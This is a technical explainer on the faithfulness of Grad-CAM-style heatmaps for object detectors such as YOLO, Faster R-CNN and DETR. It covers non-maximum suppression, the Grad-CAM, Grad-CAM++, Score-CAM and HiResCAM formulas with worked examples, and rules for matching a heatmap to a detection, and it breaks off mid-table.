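# Faithfulness of Grad-CAM-style heatmaps for object detectors

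## How an object detector works and what a faithful heatmap would show

An object detector is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and draws labelled boxes around the things in it. Each detection consists of a box, a class label such as "cup" or "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The box alone does not show which parts of the image produced it. Detectors are used in cars, medical imaging tools and security systems. According to *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026), explanation has become a requirement for such systems in automated driving.

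The usual explanation is a heatmap, or saliency map, a coloured overlay that gives each region of the image a number for its supposed importance to an output. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known method for making one. The method was built mainly for networks that classify whole images, and other researchers have since applied it to detectors. The question here is whether heat inside a box shows that the detection depended on the object's own appearance.

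### From pixels to raw predictions

Our example is a photograph of a kitchen with a sink, a tap above it, and two cups side by side on the counter. The detector first passes the photograph through its backbone, a stack of layers that slide small learned filters over the image. Each channel of a layer produces a feature map, a grid of values that are high where the channel's pattern occurs. Deeper layers have coarser grids. A block called the neck then mixes feature maps of different resolutions, and a head converts them into boxes and scores.

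Many heatmap experiments use YOLOv3, although it is old. The detector predicts boxes at three scales, with three boxes for every grid cell (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018). Each box consists of 85 numbers: four for its position and size, one "objectness" score for whether it holds any object, and 80 class scores, one for each class in COCO, a standard dataset of everyday photographs. *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023) gives the grids as 13×13, 26×26 and 52×52 cells. That makes 507 + 2,028 + 8,112 = 10,647 candidate boxes, or about 905,000 numbers, for one photograph.

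These candidates are the detector's raw predictions, and nearly all of them are useless. A confidence threshold removes the low-scoring ones. The remaining boxes tend to cluster because neighbouring grid cells often produce almost the same box around the same cup.

### Non-maximum suppression

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) thins out the clusters. It usually measures how much two boxes overlap by their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. For example, two squares 100 pixels wide, offset horizontally by 18 pixels, share 8,200 pixels and together cover 11,800, so their IoU is about 0.7.

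*FeatureNMS* (2020) describes the classical procedure for non-maximum suppression. It goes through the boxes from the highest score to the lowest, keeping a box if its IoU with every box already kept is below a threshold (0.5 is a common choice) and discarding it otherwise.

Suppose three boxes labelled "cup" have passed the confidence threshold, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Boxes A and B both surround the left cup and overlap with an IoU of 0.7. Box C surrounds the right cup and overlaps each of the others with an IoU of 0.1.

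| Box | Score | Overlap with boxes already kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | nothing kept yet | kept |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 with A, above the threshold | discarded |
| C | 0.7 | 0.1 with A, below the threshold | kept |

The detector reports A and C. It discards B, although B scored higher than C, and never uses the overlap between B and C. A was not necessarily the better box for the left cup either. The top-scoring box may not fit best, which *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019) lists as a known weakness of this greedy version.

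NMS complicates explanation in two ways. First, it selects boxes without computing new ones, so the final detection A is raw prediction A, and a heatmap method must either trace the detection back to that one candidate among thousands or match it to candidates by overlap. Second, the selection can switch abruptly from one box to another. If someone covers part of the left cup and A's score falls to 0.75 while B's stays at 0.8, NMS will keep B and drop A. The cup still has a box, slightly shifted and scoring 0.8. The experimenter therefore records a fall of 0.15 when following raw prediction A, but only 0.1 when following the reported detection.

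### Other detector designs

YOLO is a one-stage design that goes from feature maps to boxes and classes in a single step. Faster R-CNN, the standard two-stage design, first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies each one. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) starts from reference boxes of nine shapes at each grid position, roughly 20,000 for a 1000×600-pixel image. NMS at a threshold of 0.7 leaves about 2,000 proposals, and in testing the 300 best go on to the second stage. That stage takes the feature-map values inside each proposal and outputs class scores and a corrected box. Thresholding and NMS follow as before.

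The values that the second stage crops out carry information from well beyond the edges of the crop. They come from the same feature maps that the proposal network uses, and Ren and colleagues report that an image area 171 or 228 pixels across, depending on the backbone, can influence a single position of that network. For a cup 60 pixels wide, a 228-pixel square is more than fourteen times the area of the cup's box.

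*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a detector that does not use NMS. DETR starts from a fixed set of learned vectors called object queries, 100 of them for COCO according to *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023). Each query yields one box and one label, which can be "no object". COCO images contain seven annotated objects on average, so most queries should end up with that label. Training pairs every real object with exactly one query, which penalises a second box on the same object. DETR's attention layers combine information from all positions at once, so the evidence for any box can come from anywhere in the image, unrestricted by the edges of a crop or a filter.

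*Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most convolutional detectors still rely on NMS. By default, YOLO26 outputs at most 300 detections without NMS. It also has an optional head that outputs 8,400 raw predictions, which then go through NMS, and this head is usually slightly more accurate. The procedure for finding a box's score in the output of the same trained network can therefore depend on which head is used.

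### What a heatmap explains

Every Grad-CAM-style heatmap explains one number, called the target. Selvaraju and colleagues note that the target can be any output that varies smoothly enough to have a gradient, not just a class score. The gradient measures how the output changes when a value inside the network changes slightly. The heatmap has the same resolution as the layer it is computed from, which is 14×14 values in two of their networks, and software then enlarges it to cover the image. On YOLOv3's coarsest grid, each cell corresponds to 32×32 pixels of a 416-pixel image. Some of the heat that seems to spill over the edge of a small box may come only from this enlargement.

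A classifier produces one list of class scores for the whole image, so the obvious target for a heatmap is the score of the winning label. A detector's prediction for the left cup in the kitchen has at least six possible targets: its class score, its objectness and its four box values. Each has its own heatmap, and there is no reason to expect the heatmaps to agree. For example, the class score might depend on the handle, while the position of the box's left edge depends on the outline of the rim.

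Explaining a detector is harder when an image contains several objects of one class, because each object needs its own heatmap. *ODSmoothGrad* (2023) illustrates this with a photograph of two Labrador retrievers, where a classifier has one map for the label "Labrador" but a detector should have one for each dog. The paper also criticises earlier explanation methods for detectors because they explained the class but not the box values. In the comparisons of *DExT* (2022), the methods explained box decisions less well than class decisions, and no single method was the most faithful for both across all the measures.

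Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, raise a further problem with testing importance by covering parts of the image. A detector may return a very different set of boxes for the altered image, and the experimenter must then decide which of them, if any, counts as the original detection. Classifiers avoid this problem because they score the same classes for both images, so the scores can be compared directly.

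Work on these problems has lagged behind work on classifiers. In *Explaining What Machines See*, Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025) call research on explaining detectors scarce, even though they count 3,680 articles for 2024 that contain both "Explainable AI" and "Object Detection", against 1,070 for 2022. These figures probably overstate the amount of work on explaining detectors, because they include papers that only mention the two topics.

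### Faithfulness and plausibility

The vocabulary for judging explanations comes largely from research on natural language processing. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes two properties that papers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. For heatmaps, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines faithfulness more concretely. A faithful map marks all image regions that substantially influence the output, and no others.

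Plausibility can be useful. Selvaraju and colleagues observe that a complete description of the network would be perfectly faithful but unreadable, so any practical explanation gives up some faithfulness for readability. On 2,510 images, they covered patches, recorded how the classifier's score changed, and compared the changes with the heatmaps. Grad-CAM's rank correlation with the measured changes was 0.254, where 1 would mean the same ordering of patches. The three older methods tested scored between 0.168 and 0.220. Grad-CAM did best, but its correlation was still weak, and the test used classifiers, where it is clear which score the heatmap should explain.

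Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should have no part in judging faithfulness. People need an explanation because they don't know how the model works, so they can only report whether the explanation looks right. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have no connection with how the system reached any answer.

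They rule out human-made reference answers for the same reason. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes similarity to human highlights as a common measure of plausibility. In object detection, the nearest equivalent is a human annotator's box or outline. Scoring a heatmap by how much of its heat falls inside that outline measures its agreement with the annotator. The score measures something about the detector only if we also assume that the detector used nothing but the object.

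*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process, so they can only test faithfulness indirectly, with tests that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts. The common test for heatmaps is to erase the hottest regions and measure how far the target score falls. Jacovi and Goldberg link this test to the assumption, which they do not endorse, that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. That assumption would fail if either of two regions were enough to trigger a detection, because covering one would change nothing while covering both would remove the box. A heatmap gives each region only one number, so it cannot show that either region is enough on its own.

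Partly for such reasons, Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail on some inputs. They recommend asking how faithful a method is, and on which models and images, instead of whether it is faithful at all.

### The sink and the tap

The kitchen photograph contains a case where a heatmap could be faithful but not plausible. Petsiuk and colleagues found that detectors trained on COCO use the tap when detecting a sink, even when the tap lies clearly outside the box. Their heatmaps, averaged over many detected sinks, were hot above the basin, and they realised only then that COCO's annotators had not counted the tap as part of the sink. The tap is context, meaning image content outside the object that the detector uses to find or label the object. Using taps is a sound way to find sinks, because taps sit above sinks in most photographs.

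A faithful heatmap for this detection has to highlight the tap, which is outside the box. Someone checking the map might well think it was bad, because the box surrounds the basin and the heat is elsewhere. A map that highlighted the basin and ignored the tap would look better, even though it would be less faithful. Software that filled every box with red would produce maps that looked better still, because all the heat would be inside the box, but they would contain no information about the network beyond the box itself.

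Heat inside the sink's box could therefore mean either that the detector relied on the basin and the heatmap shows this correctly, or that the detector relied on the tap and the heatmap fails to show it. To tell which, someone has to cover the tap, run the detector again and check whether it still draws a box around the sink.

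## How Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM compute a heatmap

Covering only the tap tests a single region. Mapping a whole photograph this way requires covering one patch after another and running the network again each time. Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of one backward pass, and Selvaraju and colleagues describe it as typically ten times as efficient as the covering methods. It is faster because it uses values from inside the network, without testing what happens when a region is removed.

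The methods in this section come from research on image classifiers, where the target is the score of one class for the whole image. Most take the feature maps of one layer, multiply each by a weight that represents its channel's importance to the target, and sum the results. They differ in how they compute the weights.

### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM generalises an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which works only for networks that average each feature map into one number, multiply each number by a learned weight and add the results to get the class score. CAM uses the same weights to combine the feature maps into a heatmap. Networks with more layers between the feature maps and the score have no such weights, so Selvaraju and colleagues estimate weights from the gradient of the class score with respect to the feature maps.

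Call the target y, the number of grid positions N, the value of channel k at position p Aₖ(p), and the gradient of y with respect to that value gₖ(p). The procedure is:

1. Run the network forward, pick the target, and compute gₖ(p) for every channel and position in the chosen layer.
2. Average each channel's gradients into one weight: wₖ = (1/N) Σₚ gₖ(p).
3. Add up the weighted feature maps and set negative results to zero: H(p) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(p)).

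To get the heatmap H, Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values, because they want only the places that raise the score, and negative places probably belong to other classes. Without this step, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the class in question. Reversing the sign of the gradients gives a map of the places that lower the score.

Suppose the layer has two channels of 2×2 values, and the class score is the sum of channel 1's top two values minus the sum of channel 2's two right-hand values. The gradient of the score with respect to each value is then 1, −1 or 0.

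| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, value | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Channel 1, gradient | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 2, value | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Channel 2, gradient | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The score is 4 + 2 − 3 − 1 = 2. The two weights are the average gradients, 0.5 for channel 1 and −0.5 for channel 2. In the top left, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 0 = 2. The other three positions give −0.5, 2 and −0.5. Setting the negatives to zero gives a heatmap of 2, 0, 2, 0, so the whole left side is hot.

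The bottom left is as hot as the top left, although it does not affect the score. Emptying it would leave the score at 2, whereas emptying the top left would lower the score to −2. The bottom left is hot because channel 1 is strongly active there, even though the channel's weight comes from the top row.

### What the layer, the enlargement and the colours add

Grad-CAM works on any convolutional layer but is usually applied to the last one. Selvaraju and colleagues expect that layer to offer the best compromise between meaningful content and location, because deeper layers respond to more meaningful content, such as object parts, but any fully connected layers that follow discard spatial information. They also found that maps from shallower layers separate classes much less well.

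The drawback is a coarse grid. With 14×14 positions for a 224-pixel image, each value covers a square 16 pixels wide. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, point out that no choice of weights can recover detail finer than one cell. They expect, from a geometric argument, that finer layers start to help when an object covers fewer than about four cells. A cup 60 pixels wide covers about three and a half cells on a grid with 32-pixel cells. In their classifier experiments, combining layers improved localisation, though this does not necessarily mean the heatmaps were more faithful. The share of heatmaps whose hottest point fell on the object rose by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest.

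In *Winsor-CAM*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine the Grad-CAM maps of all convolutional layers and limit the influence of layers with extreme values. They also measured how the class score changed as they removed or restored pixels, starting with the hottest. On one network, the area under the removal curve (lower is better) fell from 0.242 for ordinary Grad-CAM to 0.197, and the area under the restoration curve (higher is better) rose from 0.623 to 0.656. These gains are probably an upper limit, because the main evaluation picked the best setting separately for each image, which a user without the correct answers could not do.

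Software usually enlarges the map by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values. A point halfway between a cell of 1 and a cell of 0 gets 0.5. This blending produces the smooth slopes in a typical overlay. If the software instead copies each value into a flat square, the grid becomes visible. For a photograph of a bald eagle, Wall and colleagues show a Grad-CAM map that looks distorted and noisy, particularly when enlarged by copying.

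The software then usually rescales the values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This removes all information about absolute strength. A map with values from 0.50 to 0.51 gets the same range of colors, from blue to red, as a map with values from 0 to 100. A viewer therefore can't compare two heatmaps by their brightness. A red patch only means that the region got higher values than the rest of the same map, not that it had a large effect on the score.

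### The occlusion test of 2016

Selvaraju and colleagues compared their heatmaps with the effect of covering patches of 2,510 images from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of everyday photographs.

| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |

Guided backpropagation traces the score back to individual pixels, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies its output by the Grad-CAM map. The c-MWP method passes a probability, rather than a gradient, down through the network.

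Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than all existing methods. However, its correlation with the occlusion test was 0.254. Squaring that gives about 0.06, so the order of patches in the heatmap accounts for only about 6% of the variation in their order in the test. If the values are roughly bell-shaped, Grad-CAM and the occlusion test would agree on which of two random patches matters more about 59 times in 100. CAM would agree with the test 57 times, guided backpropagation 56 times and random guessing 50 times.

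Part of the disagreement may come from the occlusion test, since a grey patch is an unusual input for a network and the patch's size affects the result. Even so, the test gives little reason to trust the details of any single heatmap.

### Grad-CAM++ and the weighted average

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) developed Grad-CAM++ because Grad-CAM often missed some objects when an image contained several of the same class, and often highlighted only part of a single object. They blamed Grad-CAM's plain average, which favours patterns that cover a large area.

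The Grad-CAM++ paper gives an example with three feature maps of 80 positions each. The maps respond to different parts of an object, covering 15, 4 and 2 positions, and the gradient is 1 wherever a map responds. Grad-CAM's weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest part gets less than a seventh of the heat of the largest because it covers fewer positions. In the kitchen photograph, a distant cup could likewise appear fainter than a near one if different channels responded to them.

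Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients and gives every remaining one its own coefficient:

wₖ = Σₚ αₖ(p) · max(0, gₖ(p))

The third step of Grad-CAM stays the same. To find the coefficients, Chattopadhyay and colleagues require that the weights, multiplied by the total activation of each channel, add up to the class score. They then differentiate this equation twice and arrive at

αₖ(p) = D₂ / (2D₂ + Sₖ D₃),

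where D₂ and D₃ are the second and third derivatives of the class score with respect to Aₖ(p), and Sₖ is the sum of all values in channel k. Higher derivatives are normally expensive. To avoid computing them, the method takes the exponential of the network's raw class score as its target, which turns them into powers of the ordinary gradient. For nonzero gradients the formula shrinks to

αₖ(p) = 1 / (2 + Sₖ gₖ(p)),

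with gₖ(p) now the gradient of the raw score. The method therefore still needs only one backward run.

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, argue that the Grad-CAM++ derivation is flawed. Its starting equation has many unknown coefficients but only one condition per class, so it has infinitely many solutions. The derivation also treats the coefficients as constants while differentiating, although they depend on the values being varied. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving αx = x² by differentiating both sides with α held constant, which gives α = 2x instead of the correct α = x.

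They also applied the formula to 10,000 images, using the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a classifier that many of these studies use. The second term in the denominator was usually small compared with 2, so nearly all coefficients were close to one half. Rescaling the map removes this constant factor, and the result is Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed before averaging. The exceptions were numerical accidents that occurred when the denominator came close to zero, producing coefficients as extreme as −1,398,101.

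Dropping the negative gradients changes the map. In the worked example, channel 2 has no positive gradients, so its weight falls to zero and only channel 1 remains. The rescaled heatmap becomes 1, 0.5 in the top row and 1, 0 in the bottom row. The top right gets hotter, even though channel 2's value there lowers the score by more than channel 1's raises it. The bottom left is still as hot as the top left, although it has no effect on the score.

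### Score-CAM and masked images

*Score-CAM* (Wang and colleagues, 2019) does not use gradients, because they can vanish where a network's response has levelled off and they describe only the effect of small changes. In one example from the paper, Grad-CAM gave three channels weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. When Wang and colleagues kept only the image region that each channel highlighted, the channel with the largest weight raised the class score the least.

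Score-CAM measures that rise directly and uses it to set the weight. For each channel of the chosen layer, the procedure is:

1. Enlarge the feature map to the size of the image and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. Call the result the mask Mₖ.
2. Multiply the image X by the mask, so that regions where the channel is inactive go dark.
3. Run the network on the masked image and subtract its score for a baseline image B: cₖ = f(X · Mₖ) − f(B).

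The weights are wₖ = exp(cₖ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ), so they are positive and sum to 1. Three channels with score increases of 2, 1 and 0 would get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The heatmap is again the weighted sum of the feature maps with negative values set to zero. Because every weight is positive, even a channel that counts against the class adds slightly to the heatmap wherever it is active.

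Score-CAM runs the network once per channel, which means 512 runs for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found it about eight times slower than the gradient methods on their equipment.

The papers that introduced Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM offered evidence that these methods are more faithful than Grad-CAM, mostly using a measure called the average drop. The experimenter multiplies the image by the heatmap, which darkens regions with low heatmap values, and records the percentage fall in the class score. If the score falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the drop is 50%. A lower drop is better because a good heatmap should leave visible the regions the network uses. *AgroVisNet*, a plant-disease study, recently applied the measure to its own small classifier.

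| Study | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues, ImageNet | 46.6% | 36.8% | – |
| Wang and colleagues, ImageNet | 47.8% | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| *AgroVisNet* (2026), leaf images | 41.5% | 61.6% | – |

The large advantage of Grad-CAM++ in its original test almost disappears in the second study and reverses in the third. The protocols differ somewhat, as Wang and colleagues blacked out half of the pixels in every image. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports the same reversal in another small classifier. Removing the hottest pixels first lowered the score faster with Grad-CAM (area under the curve of 0.081, against 0.110 for Grad-CAM++). The Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand, while the Grad-CAM++ maps were tight around the fingers. The paper attributes the result to the network gathering evidence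 from the whole hand. On this evidence, neither method is more faithful in general.

Score-CAM's lead on average drop calls for caution for a different reason. Average drop is lower for heatmaps that keep the score high when used to mask the image, and Score-CAM chooses its weights by masking the image and measuring the score. We should therefore expect it to have some advantage on this metric even if it describes the network no better than the other methods.

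### The objection to averaging

In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) argue that Grad-CAM can highlight places the network did not use, such as the idle corner in the worked example. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients into a single weight, so the weighted feature map keeps the pattern of the original map, or reverses it if the weight is negative. If the network uses a channel in one corner and ignores it in another, the heatmap cannot show the difference.

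Their remedy, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each value by its own gradient:

H(p) = max(0, Σₖ gₖ(p) · Aₖ(p))

LayerCAM, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, designed to get usable maps from earlier and finer layers, also works position by position. It sets negative gradients to zero first:

H(p) = max(0, Σₖ max(0, gₖ(p)) · Aₖ(p))

On the worked example, the two formulas give different results from Grad-CAM and from each other. The table below shows all the rescaled maps, and its last row gives the measured effect of emptying each position.

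| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| LayerCAM | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| HiResCAM | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in score when emptied | −4 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

HiResCAM marks only the position whose net contribution to the score is positive. LayerCAM also marks the top right, because it includes channel 1's positive contribution there but leaves out channel 2's larger negative contribution.

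HiResCAM is exactly right here because the score is a weighted sum of the feature-map values. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exactly right for every network in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. The gradients then equal that layer's weights, so the products in the formula are the terms that the network adds to get the score. They have no proof for either method when more layers follow the feature maps.

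Averaging the gradient over each channel loses nothing in networks that average each feature map before a single final layer, as common classifiers such as ResNet and DenseNet do. The gradient is then the same at every position in a channel, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps at the last convolutional layer. To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin had to build versions of ResNet and DenseNet without the feature-map averaging. Detector heads put further layers between the backbone and the score of a particular box, so the gradient varies with position. Averaging it also discards information about which of two similar objects, such as two cups, the heatmap is meant to explain.

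Draelos and Carin measured the distance between each heatmap and the locations their models used. It was zero for HiResCAM and between 0.63 and 3.03 for Grad-CAM, depending on the class and the network. The zeros follow from the proof, so only the Grad-CAM distances are new information.

They also paid online workers to compare the two maps for 250 image-class pairs. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM as the more focused map in 80% of answers and HiResCAM in 13%. Grad-CAM's maps thus looked more plausible despite being less faithful, which can mislead in practice. In chest scans, HiResCAM placed the evidence for two lung abnormalities in the lungs, whereas Grad-CAM, applied to the same network, highlighted the heart and the body wall.

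### Heat where the network is blind

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the objection with a trained network whose output could not depend on part of the image. They took a version of VGG-16 whose last feature maps have 14 rows and permanently zeroed all connections from the bottom nine rows to later layers. Because the filters overlap, the top five rows still receive information from well down the image, so only the lowest 54 of the 224 pixel rows (24% of the image) could not affect the output. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design with those connections intact.

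The test images showed two animals of the same kind, one above the other, with the lower one in the blind strip. Taimeskhanov and colleagues made 100 of these images by pasting together photographs and another 100 with an image generator. To measure how much of each heatmap lay in the strip, they calculated the square root of the summed squared heat there as a percentage of the same quantity for the whole map.

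| Method | Pasted images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| HiResCAM | 0 | 0 |

A uniform heatmap would score about 49 on this measure, since the square root of 0.24 is 0.49. Grad-CAM's maps were therefore cooler in the strip than elsewhere, but they should have been zero there. Someone looking at these overlays could easily conclude that the network had used the lower animal. Score-CAM uses no gradients, but it fails too because it also applies one weight to a whole feature map. Grad-CAM passed an earlier check in which researchers scrambled a network's weights, so passing that check does not rule out this fault.

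Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that when an untrained network cannot use the lower half of the image, Grad-CAM still gives positive heat there on average, at any point where the image isn't blank, provided the network has more than 20 filters. The trained network is stronger evidence, because with random weights the weighted sum is as likely to be negative as positive, and setting the negative values to zero leaves a positive average.

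HiResCAM scored perfectly, but its map omitted areas that could affect the output. The map was blank over the lowest 61% of the image, although only the lowest 24% could not affect the network's output. Objects in the band between could affect it through the upper rows of the feature maps, but HiResCAM marks that influence at the cells in those rows, higher up than the objects themselves. Its proof applies to positions in the feature map, where each cell depends on a much larger area of the photograph than the square it covers in the overlay. All the methods in this section share this weakness, which matters for context such as the tap because evidence from outside a box can reach the detector through cells inside it.

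Later papers build on the objection to averaging. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues (2026) arrange the gradients in a table with one row per position and one column per channel. Averaging replaces every value in a column with the column's mean, which is exact only if each channel's gradient is the same at every position. They prove that the averaged table is never closer to the original than the best approximation built from a single spatial pattern, so its bound on the error in predicting small changes of the score is never lower. In the worked example, the squared gradients sum to 4. Averaging loses 2 of that, the best single pattern loses 1, and HiResCAM loses nothing. However, the proof applies to small changes inside the network, and hiding an object causes a large one. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) raises the same objection for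 networks that label every pixel. Its remedy combines position-by-position gradients with the measured effect of masking regions.

The choice between the newer formulas can determine whether the hottest point of a detector's heatmap lies inside the object's box. In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) trained a Faster R-CNN to find harbour seals in aerial photographs and applied LayerCAM and HiResCAM to it. LayerCAM's hottest point fell inside the annotated box for 125 of 132 seals, and HiResCAM's for 92. The detector and photographs were the same, so the difference came from the formulas. Masking the seals removed 97% of the detections, which confirms that the detector relied on the animals. It does not show that LayerCAM is more faithful, because masking a whole seal does not test which heatmap better ranks the regions within the seal or the ice around it.

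## Matching a heatmap to a detection after non-maximum suppression

A Grad-CAM-style heatmap needs a target, and the box that a detector reports often cannot serve as one. Packaged detectors usually return only the boxes that survive non-maximum suppression (NMS), often as plain numbers without the record of calculations that backpropagation needs. For example, the heatmap tool for YOLO detectors from OpenMMLab, an open-source vision software project, turns off gradient recording whenever it runs the detector normally.

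Programmers commonly get a target for one reported cup in one of two ways. They can keep the index of the raw prediction that survived NMS and backpropagate from its score, or they can rerun the detector on altered versions of the photograph and look each time for the box that best matches the original detection.

### Tracing the surviving raw prediction

Every box that survives NMS is one of the raw predictions, so the programmer only has to find out which one. The NMS function in MMCV, OpenMMLab's base library, returns the surviving boxes together with their indices.

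These indices refer to the list that NMS received, which is usually shorter than the full list of raw predictions. Suppose boxes A and B around the left cup and box C around the right cup are raw predictions 4,117, 4,118 and 6,020. After the confidence threshold they occupy positions 0, 1 and 2, and NMS returns 0 and 2. The programmer has to convert position 2 back to 6,020. Otherwise the code would produce a heatmap for raw prediction 2, an unrelated box around perhaps a patch of wall, without an error message.

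In *Explaining YOLO*, Kirchknopf, Slijepčević and colleagues (2022) traced boxes this way in a small version of YOLOv3 with five road-traffic classes. They reversed NMS to find the output values behind a box, then made separate heatmaps for its objectness and class score. Each explanation took about half a second. *YOLO* (2022) also starts from single output values, with separate maps for a box's horizontal position, vertical position, width, height, confidence and class probability. The position maps are easy to misread because, if the method keeps only positive contributions, a map for horizontal position marks what pushes the box to the right but omits what pushes it to the left.

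Even with the right target, the heatmap may not single out the right object. Petsiuk and colleagues explain why for the last layer of YOLOv3. Each channel in that layer holds one quantity, such as the "cup" score for one of the three box shapes, at every grid position. The class score of box A is one value in one channel, so its gradient is 1 at that value and 0 everywhere else. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each channel, which gives this channel a small positive weight and every other channel a weight of zero. The heatmap therefore shows that channel's cup scores for the entire photograph and highlights both cups.

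Moving back one layer does not help if the last layer handles each grid position separately, as it does in Kirchknopf and colleagues' network. Call the last layer's learned weights for the cup score vₖ. The gradient of box A's score is vₖ at A's own position and zero elsewhere, so its average over N positions is vₖ/N. The heatmap at any position q is then

H(q) = max(0, (1/N) Σₖ vₖ Aₖ(q)).

Apart from a constant, the sum is the cup score at position q, so this is the same class-level heatmap as before. The derivation fits what Kirchknopf and colleagues saw in a street scene. Their class map for one detected pedestrian mostly highlighted people in general, and their objectness map highlighted wherever the network's output indicated a possible object.

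OpenMMLab's tool avoids this by not averaging. According to a comment in the code, averaging is unreasonable for detection, and the tool's "GradCAM" method uses HiResCAM's formula. Two papers can therefore both report Grad-CAM heatmaps for YOLO detectors but have computed them with different formulas.

The choice of layer can also confine the heat to the object. PaddleDetection's *Object detection grad_cam heatmap* describes a tool that makes maps for predicted boxes and, for Faster R-CNN, lets users choose between the backbone's feature maps and the values the detector crops from them for its proposals. The cropped values have no positions outside the proposal, so a map made from them cannot mark the tap above a sink. Any influence the tap has on the detection through those values will appear as heat on the basin.

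### Finding the same box in an altered image

Score-CAM and other methods that test changes directly need a rule for recognising the original box in the new output. The pytorch-grad-cam library, by Jacob Gildenblat and contributors, uses a simple one:

match = IoU + class score, if IoU is above 0.5 and the label is unchanged; otherwise 0.

OpenMMLab uses the same rule for its gradient-free methods. Its code first picks the new box with the largest overlap, then checks the label. Suppose covering part of the cup produces a "bowl" box with an IoU of 0.85 and leaves a "cup" box with an IoU of 0.80. The match is 0, although the detector still detects the cup.

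D-RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, hides random parts of the image many times and measures how well the original detection survives. It compares the original detection t with each raw prediction j by multiplying three numbers:

similarity = IoU(Lₜ, Lⱼ) × (Pₜ · Pⱼ) / (‖Pₜ‖ ‖Pⱼ‖) × Oⱼ

Here L is a box's position, P its list of class probabilities and O its objectness. The middle factor is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when the classes appear in the same proportions and 0 when no class has a nonzero probability in both. Petsiuk and colleagues drop the last factor for detectors without an objectness score, such as Faster R-CNN. D-RISE then takes the highest similarity over all the raw predictions for the altered image.

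With an IoU of 0.8, a cosine similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.95, the result is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684. Petsiuk and colleagues chose a product so that one low factor makes the result low. The table uses the same cosine similarity and objectness, with an assumed class score of 0.9 for the pytorch-grad-cam rule.

| IoU with the original box | pytorch-grad-cam rule | D-RISE |
|---|---|---|
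| 1.00 | 1.90 | 0.855 |
| 0.80 | 1.70 | 0.684 |
| 0.51 | 1.41 | 0.436 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.419 |

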